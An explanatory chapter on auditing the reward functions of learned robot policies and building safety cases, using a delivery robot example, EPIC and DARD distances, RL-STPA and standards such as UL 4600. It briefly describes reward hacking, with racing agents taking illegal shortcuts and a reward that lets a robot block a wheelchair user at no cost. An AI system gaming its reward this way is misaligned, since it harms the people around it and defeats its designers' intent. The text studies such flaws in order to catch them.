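A designer can also compare two formulas directly, without asking people to rank trips. The difficulty is that two formulas can look different and still lead to the same best policy, for example because one is double the other or includes a potential-based shaping reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. It first replaces each reward R with

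R(s, a, s′) + E[γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from recorded data. To see what this does, suppose R is nothing but shaping, γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and let m be the average potential. The three added terms are then γ²m − γ·Φ(s′), Φ(s) − γm and γm − γ²m. They sum to Φ(s) − γ·Φ(s′), which exactly cancels R.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that rise and fall in proportion, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes, scale, constant shifts and shaping do not affect the distance.

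EPIC ignores potential shaping and the scale of a reward, which can be a mistake for a robot whose trips end early. The delivery robot's original reward gives points for net progress and deducts C for a collision. Without discounting, net progress is a difference in potential at every step, provided the data records where each crash happened, so EPIC removes it. Only the collision penalty is left, and because EPIC ignores its scale, the distance between the rewards with C = 150 and C = 10,000,000 is zero. Yet the robot needs 1.5 km of progress to offset a collision under the first reward and 100,000 km under the second. Shaping is harmless only if the potential drops to zero when a trip ends, and the EPIC calculation doesn't include that condition.

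EPIC can also be unreliable for learned rewards. It combines states at random, so it evaluates rewards for transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot jumping across a room. A neural network that wasn't trained on such jumps may give them any value. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes DARD, which uses a model of how the robot moves to restrict the comparison to transitions that are possible or nearly so.

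The EPIC and DARD distances were both tested on a simulated agent that has to reach a goal among bouncing balls. Policies trained on one learned reward performed as well as those trained on a shaped version of the true reward. That learned reward had an EPIC distance of 0.69 from the true reward, about the same as an unrelated reward, but a DARD distance of only 0.03. On a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. The policy trained on the reward with the smaller EPIC distance had an average return of 33, while the policy trained on the other had an average return of 82. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly but narrowly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064.

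DARD has trouble when all the transitions available from a state earn nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues warn that this can happen with robots that have short time steps and smooth rewards. The delivery robot is an example, since it can gain or lose at most 0.01 points of progress in 100 ms.

*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general framework for such distances. All three need a reference reward to measure from, and a team that already had a correct one could train on it. If the reference has a fault, a candidate with the same fault will be at distance zero. The distances are most useful in research, where a simulator supplies the true reward, or for detecting changes introduced by a rewrite that was meant to make none.

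### Looking inside a learned reward

A designer can read the weights of a learned reward if it is a weighted sum of named features. Anyone who looked at the aggressive Gran Turismo reward would have seen that it barely penalized collisions. A neural network that scores camera images has no list of named features and weights to read.

Saliency methods estimate which parts of an input affect the output. One simple version covers a small patch of an image, records how much the score changes, and repeats this across the image. Suppose a learned courtesy score drops when a delivery robot passes close to a woman outside a shop. If covering the woman changes the score, the score probably depends on her. If covering her makes no difference but covering the shop sign does, the network may have learned to associate this street with complaints.

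*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied saliency methods, which highlight important pixels, to learned rewards. It found that the rewards often depended on incidental features of the environment, but the methods also often highlighted changes in the reward that didn't matter. Shaping is one reason to expect this, because a network can learn a score that varies widely from place to place without affecting the best route. Auditors can use a saliency map to choose which trips to stage as tests, but the map isn't a test by itself.

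### Searching for bad trips that score well

The audit of the draft depended on someone thinking of a robot that drives in loops. A more systematic approach is to name a bad outcome and look for the highest-return trip that includes it. If that trip scores as high as a good delivery, the reward function gives the robot no incentive to avoid the outcome.

This exposes a fault in the corrected reward function. Suppose the bad outcome is that a wheelchair user has to leave the pavement because of the robot. In the highest-scoring trip with that outcome, the robot stops across a narrow stretch for 100 seconds while the person bumps down the kerb, and delivers the meal after 1,100 seconds. The penalty for being close to people is multiplied by the square of the robot's speed, so it loses no points while stationary. The trip returns 100 points, the same as a considerate one. The team could deduct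 points for every second that someone has to wait for the robot or go round it on the road.

For a written reward, a designer can often find such trips on paper, and a planner can search a simulator for more. With a learned reward, the search may turn up trips that score well only because they are unlike anything in the network's training data. These are still worth showing to people if the robot could physically make them. The corrected-trajectory test can then show whether the bad outcome itself raised the return.

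Training a policy can uncover ways to earn high returns that designers miss. When Ma and colleagues trained their racing drivers, some took illegal shortcuts, so the researchers began to measure time spent off the course as well as collisions. All ten final drivers stayed within the limits for both when a person commented on the best driver after each round, compared with three of ten when a language model commented instead.

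### What the formula leaves open

Even a correct reward function doesn't determine what a robot will do after training. In the bouncing-balls experiment, Wulfe and colleagues trained one set of policies on the true reward and another on the true reward with potential-based shaping. The two rewards are equivalent, and both EPIC and DARD measured a distance of zero between them. But the policies trained on the true reward averaged a return of 9.6, while those trained with shaping averaged 12.0, because shaping made the task easier to learn. Conversely, the CaRL driving reward fails the ordering test, but the car trained with it hit far fewer pedestrians than an earlier system did.

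The tests also cover only outcomes that someone has thought of. The corrected delivery reward passed the preference check and had a perfect coefficient even though it allowed the robot to force a wheelchair user into the road, because none of the six trips included a wheelchair user. Collecting more choices between those trips would not have revealed the problem. A team is more likely to find such cases if people who use the pavement, including wheelchair users, help choose the trips as well as rank them.

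## The review before deployment

A company with a sound reward function still has to decide whether the trained robot is safe enough to release. In many safety-critical industries, developers justify that decision with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case for the delivery robot on a wide suburban pavement therefore doesn't cover the same robot on a crowded market street.

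The argument starts with a broad claim, for example that the robot hits people less than once per 100,000 km on its route. The team divides this into narrower claims until it can support each one with evidence. A reward audit can support the claim that training gave the robot no incentive to endanger people, but the team needs to test the finished robot to show how it behaves.

### Tracing one hazard

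The corrected delivery reward let the robot block a narrow pavement without losing points, even if a wheelchair user had to bump down the kerb to get past. A hazard analysis might have found this before anyone wrote the reward. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed. STPA treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and then the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.

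The table follows the blocked pavement from the possible loss to a release decision. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Entry for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Loss | Injury to a person |
| Hazard | The robot blocks a pavement too narrow for a wheelchair to pass it |
| Unsafe actions | Stops in the narrow stretch instead of backing out, backs out too late, or sets off again too soon |
| Requirement | Someone leaves the pavement because of the robot in at most 1 of 10,000 meetings on narrow stretches |
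| Constraint in training | A separate limit on how often this happens |
| Tests | 30,000 simulated meetings, and 300 staged ones with wheelchair users on a closed pavement, all without such an event |
| Release decision | Wide pavements only |

The requirement affects how the team trains the robot. Suppose the team had deducted 5 points for every second that someone spends on the road going round the robot. The robot would lose 30 points if a wheelchair user took six seconds to get past. If the robot is already late and is 200 m into a narrow stretch, backing out and driving the stretch again takes 400 seconds, which loses it 40 points at 0.1 points per second. The robot would therefore score higher by staying where it is. A larger deduction would fix this case but might fail on a longer stretch, so the team sets a limit and has the algorithm find the size of the deduction.

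Neither a deduction nor a limit has any effect if the simulated pedestrians always wait for the robot to move. The simulator has to include and count people who walk into the road to get around the robot.

The release decision depends on how much the tests can prove. If someone has to leave the pavement in a fraction p of meetings, the chance of n meetings without such an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit, which is about 3/n when n is large. The 30,000 simulated meetings therefore support the required rate of 1 in 10,000, but only in the simulator. The 300 staged meetings support a rate of only 1 in 100. The team doesn't have enough real evidence for narrow pavements, so it keeps the robot off them.

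### A hazard analysis for learned policies

Ordinary STPA includes a diagram of which controller commands which part of the system. The analyst asks how each command could lead to a hazard. This doesn't work well for a learned policy, because a single neural network turns sensor readings into actions and has no separate steering or braking controller to examine.

Senczyszyn and colleagues replace the diagram with the phases of the robot's mission. Their method, RL-STPA, has the following steps:

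1. Name the losses, the hazards and the limits the robot must respect.
2. Divide the mission into phases, such as take-off, obstacle avoidance and landing.
3. Train one policy on the whole mission, then test it on each phase separately.
4. List the unsafe actions in each phase. An action may be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or too weak or too strong.
5. Add disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and slow motors to find out when the unsafe actions occur.
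6. Restrict where the robot may operate, or change the reward function and the training conditions and return to step 2.

They tried the method on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package in a forest. Its requirements included staying at least 25 cm from obstacles and delivering within 50 cm of the target. After 20 million steps of training, they tested how well it flew round a single tree in different winds. Each success rate appears to come from 20 flights. The last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

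| Wind | Success rate | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 14% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 22% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 65% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 78% |

The drop from 100% to 40% is far too large to be chance, so 20 flights were enough to find a serious weakness. But they are too few to show that the drone is safe in calm air, where it might still fail on one flight in seven.

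The success rate also doesn't show when the drone flew closer to a tree than the permitted 25 cm. In calm air it got round the tree every time, but it sometimes broke this limit. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded on 90% of flights and broke the limit several times.

The drone broke one of the safety requirements set by Senczyszyn and colleagues without any wind, and it failed on one flight in 20 at 4.5 m/s. These results don't support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those in training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s and obstacles that don't vary in size.

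The researchers then changed the reward function to penalise flying too close to obstacles and added three million training steps at each wind level, but left the results of these changes to future work. The study is therefore good evidence that this kind of analysis can find weaknesses in a policy, but it doesn't show that changing the reward fixed them.

### How far a robot has to drive

The same calculation works for distance. If a robot collides r times per kilometre on average, the chance that it drives d km without a collision is e^(−rd). To rule out a rate of r with 95% confidence, the team needs this chance to be 5% or less, so d must be at least about 3/r. For a limit of one collision per 100,000 km, this gives the earlier figure of 300,000 km.

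A fleet of 100 robots, each driving 12 hours a day, could cover that distance in about 70 days. But the company would be testing the robots around the public before it knew whether they met the limit. If they collided exactly as often as the limit allows, the fleet would have three collisions on average during the test.

A robot also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that collides once per 200,000 km, half the permitted rate, would complete 300,000 km without a collision only 22% of the time, and one that collides once per million km would do so 74% of the time. A team can choose a test that allows one collision, but that test must cover about 474,000 km, and the team has to choose it in advance.

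The calculation assumes that the test resembles the robot's future work and that the policy stays the same throughout. Simulated kilometres are much cheaper, but they are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator predicts real collisions. For most teams, a realistic case for deployment will probably combine a long simulated test, a much shorter real one, a safety filter and a narrow set of permitted conditions.

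### The York method and its extension

The University of York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues divides the safety case for a machine learning component into six stages. The team defines what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, turns this into detailed requirements, prepares data, trains the model, verifies it and integrates it into the system. At the end of each stage, the team writes the corresponding part of the safety argument. The team can return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

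The method does not determine the acceptable level of risk, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking it from an existing system, standards or the views of people who know the setting. They wrote the guidance mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples.

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt it to reinforcement learning. A learning robot generates its own data, so they replace the data sets with three plans, one each for training, the developers' own tests and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they build the system. The developers must log the reward function and any separate cost function.

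Their example resembles the delivery robot. A simulated wheeled vehicle carries goods to a destination and must avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. Its reward function gives points for getting closer to the destination and deducts them for entering an unsafe zone or hitting the obstacle. The table compares the requirements with the results.

| Measure | Required | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 starts near the obstacle |
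|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived before its energy ran out | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met every requirement in the random trials but spent longer in unsafe zones than allowed when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the planning stage instead of releasing the vehicle. This is a strong argument for a separate verification team, because the weakness appeared in 250 well-chosen trials but not in 1,500 random ones.

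Some of the other results are less conclusive. With 1,000 trials, chance alone can move a success rate by about three percentage points either way, so 60.2% doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. With 250 trials the margin is about six points, so 57.6% doesn't establish that the true rate is below 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones also applies to each mission, but the test results are only averages, and an average of 16 steps could include many missions well above 20.

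The published formulas contain two errors that a reviewer ought to catch. The reward is the points for progress minus a cost, but the printed cost of a collision is −10, so the formula as written gives the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The team also ran a formal check on a simplified model of the vehicle, and the printed conditions for that check swap the labels for arriving and colliding. Read literally, they require the vehicle to collide on at least 60% of missions and arrive on at most 10%.

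These are probably mistakes in the paper and not in the software, since successes rose much faster than collisions during training. They still suggest that a reviewer should check the code that ran as well as the written formula. Imrie and colleagues also omit the value of the factor that multiplies progress, so a reader can't calculate how much progress offsets a collision.

### Records of the reward and outside review

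A safety case describes a system at release, but the system's reward function may change many times before and after. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that the developer keeps updating. The document's six sections cover basic details, the system's purpose, the people it affects, and its implementation, evaluation and maintenance.

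The developer explains how it chose and scaled the reward terms, how it measures each one, and which known cases of reward hacking could apply. It also lists measures relevant to oversight that the reward omits, and explains why. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it. If the team cut a delivery robot's collision penalty from 500 to 40 because the robot stayed parked, an outsider could find that decision in the changelog and object to it.

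Gilbert and colleagues want the developer to set a schedule for revising the report and to name events that require an earlier revision. Examples include a safety measure crossing a set threshold and an audit request from a group with the right to demand one. For the delivery robot, that group might be local wheelchair users.

They also ask developers to watch how a system changes its surroundings. Pedestrians who learn that the delivery robot always gives way might start walking straight at it, and the team would then need to check whether the robot's training still covers the conditions on the street. Their worked examples are a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic control project, so the format still needs testing on a robot that moves among the public.

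*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) sets out a longer-term aim of making such reports part of a certification procedure for deployed systems. The intended readers include regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission. Certification would require a standard format. Other agencies could also use the reports as a record on which to base their objections.

*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) proposes that a group of auditors watch the robot perform each task, divide the recording into short segments, and mark each segment as acceptable or not. The robot would come with a specification sheet giving the share of acceptable segments for each task, so that a buyer knows where to avoid using it. During training, the auditors would also replace the reward function with another from a prepared set whenever they saw unacceptable behaviour.

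The share of acceptable segments is a poor measure of safety because it gives every fault the same weight. Suppose auditors divide the delivery robot's trips into ten-second segments. A robot that drives well until it hits a child at the halfway point gets 49 of 50 segments right, or 98%. That is a higher score than the 95% for a robot that delivers the meal but follows people too closely for 50 seconds, which gets 95 of 100 segments right. The sheet would need to list serious events separately.

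Bharadhwaj admits that the proposal isn't yet practical. People can't watch a robot train for hours or days, a changing reward makes learning harder, and someone still has to write the alternative reward functions. Abouelazm and colleagues see a similar problem with checking rewards by hand and call for automatic validation. As a first step, they suggest programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. These could find bad behaviour faster than a person could, though someone would still have to define what counts as bad.

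### Standards and disclosure

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published the first edition in April of that year, and the third edition added self-driving lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The developer must write a safety case that covers a prescribed list of topics, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the safety-relevant parts of the design process.

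A reward function could easily come under the design process, but UL 4600 doesn't prescribe any technology, so a developer can choose how to deal with it. The standard also sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, so two companies could write complete safety cases for delivery robots with very different collision limits. Underwriters Laboratories expects later standards to adapt UL 4600 to specialised products.

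ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL Solutions, which sells training on it, lists the document's main topics as assurance arguments, safety requirements, data, safety analysis, development tools and measures after deployment. That list has no separate item for training objectives, but a team could treat a faulty reward as a cause of failure in its safety analysis.

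The most direct treatment of rewards is in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, guidance without legal force from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a UK professional network. For reinforcement learning, the Club advises that the reward function should encourage the desired behaviour and leave no loopholes for reward hacking. Because a policy may exploit flaws in its simulator, the Club also suggests training in one simulator and evaluating in another. It acknowledges that maintaining two simulators is expensive and that comparing their results may be difficult.

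Requiring a reward function to have no loopholes is a demanding standard, because nearly every usable reward function is hackable in the formal sense. A developer can more realistically claim to have searched for loopholes using stated methods and fixed the ones it found. The safety case should then describe the search so that a reviewer can judge how thorough it was.

According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a developer can meet the standard without revealing the technical content of its safety case to the public or any third party. An assessment report describes how far the developer has met the standard, but not what the safety case contains. A city council that received such a report for the delivery robot would still not know how large the reward function's penalty is for hitting a pedestrian, or whether there is any penalty for forcing someone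 off the pavement.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private, since a reward function may contain years of engineering work. But they could publish the indifference point, the list of outcomes and the limits on collisions without revealing the shaping terms or the training method. Some researchers, including the designers of the guide robot Milo, already disclose more than this.

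### Judging the robot or the reward

Some engineers might argue that a review should examine only the finished robot, because pedestrians are hurt by what the robot does, whatever reward function it was trained on. Earlier examples partly support this view. The CaRL car drove well despite a faulty reward, and incomplete training can make a robot behave badly even when its reward is sound. Imrie and colleagues also warn reviewers not to rely on the reward when verifying a policy.

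This argument is unconvincing because testing cannot cover everything the robot might do. Suppose two delivery robots each drive 30,000 km without a collision. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that each collides less than once per 10,000 km, and that limit is ten times the permitted rate. The robots have the same test results, but if one was trained with a collision penalty of 40 and the other with a penalty of 10,000,000, reviewers have good reason to be more suspicious of the first, particularly in situations where avoiding a collision means giving up a delivery.

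Safety engineers usually make up for the limits of testing by understanding how a component works, but this is very difficult with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers that nobody chose individually. The reward function is one of the few parts of the design that a reviewer can read. A reviewer can also calculate an indifference point in minutes, whereas testing a fleet takes months.

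A review of the reward is most useful for deciding what to test. If the formula has no penalty for blocking the pavement, the team should test how the robot behaves when it meets people on narrow pavements. If it gives more points for arriving early, the team should test the robot when it is late. If the review finds a fault in the reward, the team should delay the release until it corrects the fault or shows with targeted tests that the policy doesn't exploit it.

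A clean audit shouldn't reduce the amount of testing. The audit shows what the robot had an incentive to learn, and nobody has measured how often robots with audited rewards are safe. A team that cut its test from 300,000 km to 100,000 km because the reward looked sound would be guessing at the results of the other 200,000 km.

### What happens when the reward changes

Suppose the delivery team adds its limit on people leaving the pavement and retrains the robot. The robot backs out of narrow stretches, as intended, but it now reverses much more often and may hit someone walking behind it. Tests of the old policy would include very little reversing, so they would provide almost no evidence about this danger.

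The team can still use the hazard analysis, requirements and test scenarios after retraining, but should add reversing to all three. The test results apply only to the old policy. Even with the same reward function, different training runs can produce different policies, so a small change to the formula does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

The Safety Critical Systems Club compares successive versions of a learned component to variants of a software product. Testing an earlier variant gives some confidence in a later one, but less as the number of variants grows. The Club suggests keeping a minimum set of tests that every new version must pass. For the delivery robot, this set should include every situation in which an earlier version failed.

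Repeated testing also raises the chance that a robot passes by luck. A robot that averages one collision per 100,000 km has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 km without one. If a team trains and tests ten such robots, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The team could then present that robot's record as strong evidence of safety, even though the robot is no safer than the other nine. A safety case should therefore report every version the team tested, including those that failed.

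Frequent retraining may also make the full test impossible. The fleet of 100 robots needs about 70 days to cover 300,000 km, so a company that releases a new policy every month would never finish testing one. It could retrain less often or rely more on evidence that still applies after retraining, such as tests of a safety filter that can stay the same when the policy changes. The company would still have to test the filter with each new policy, because the policy may bring the robot into situations that the filter has rarely had to handle.
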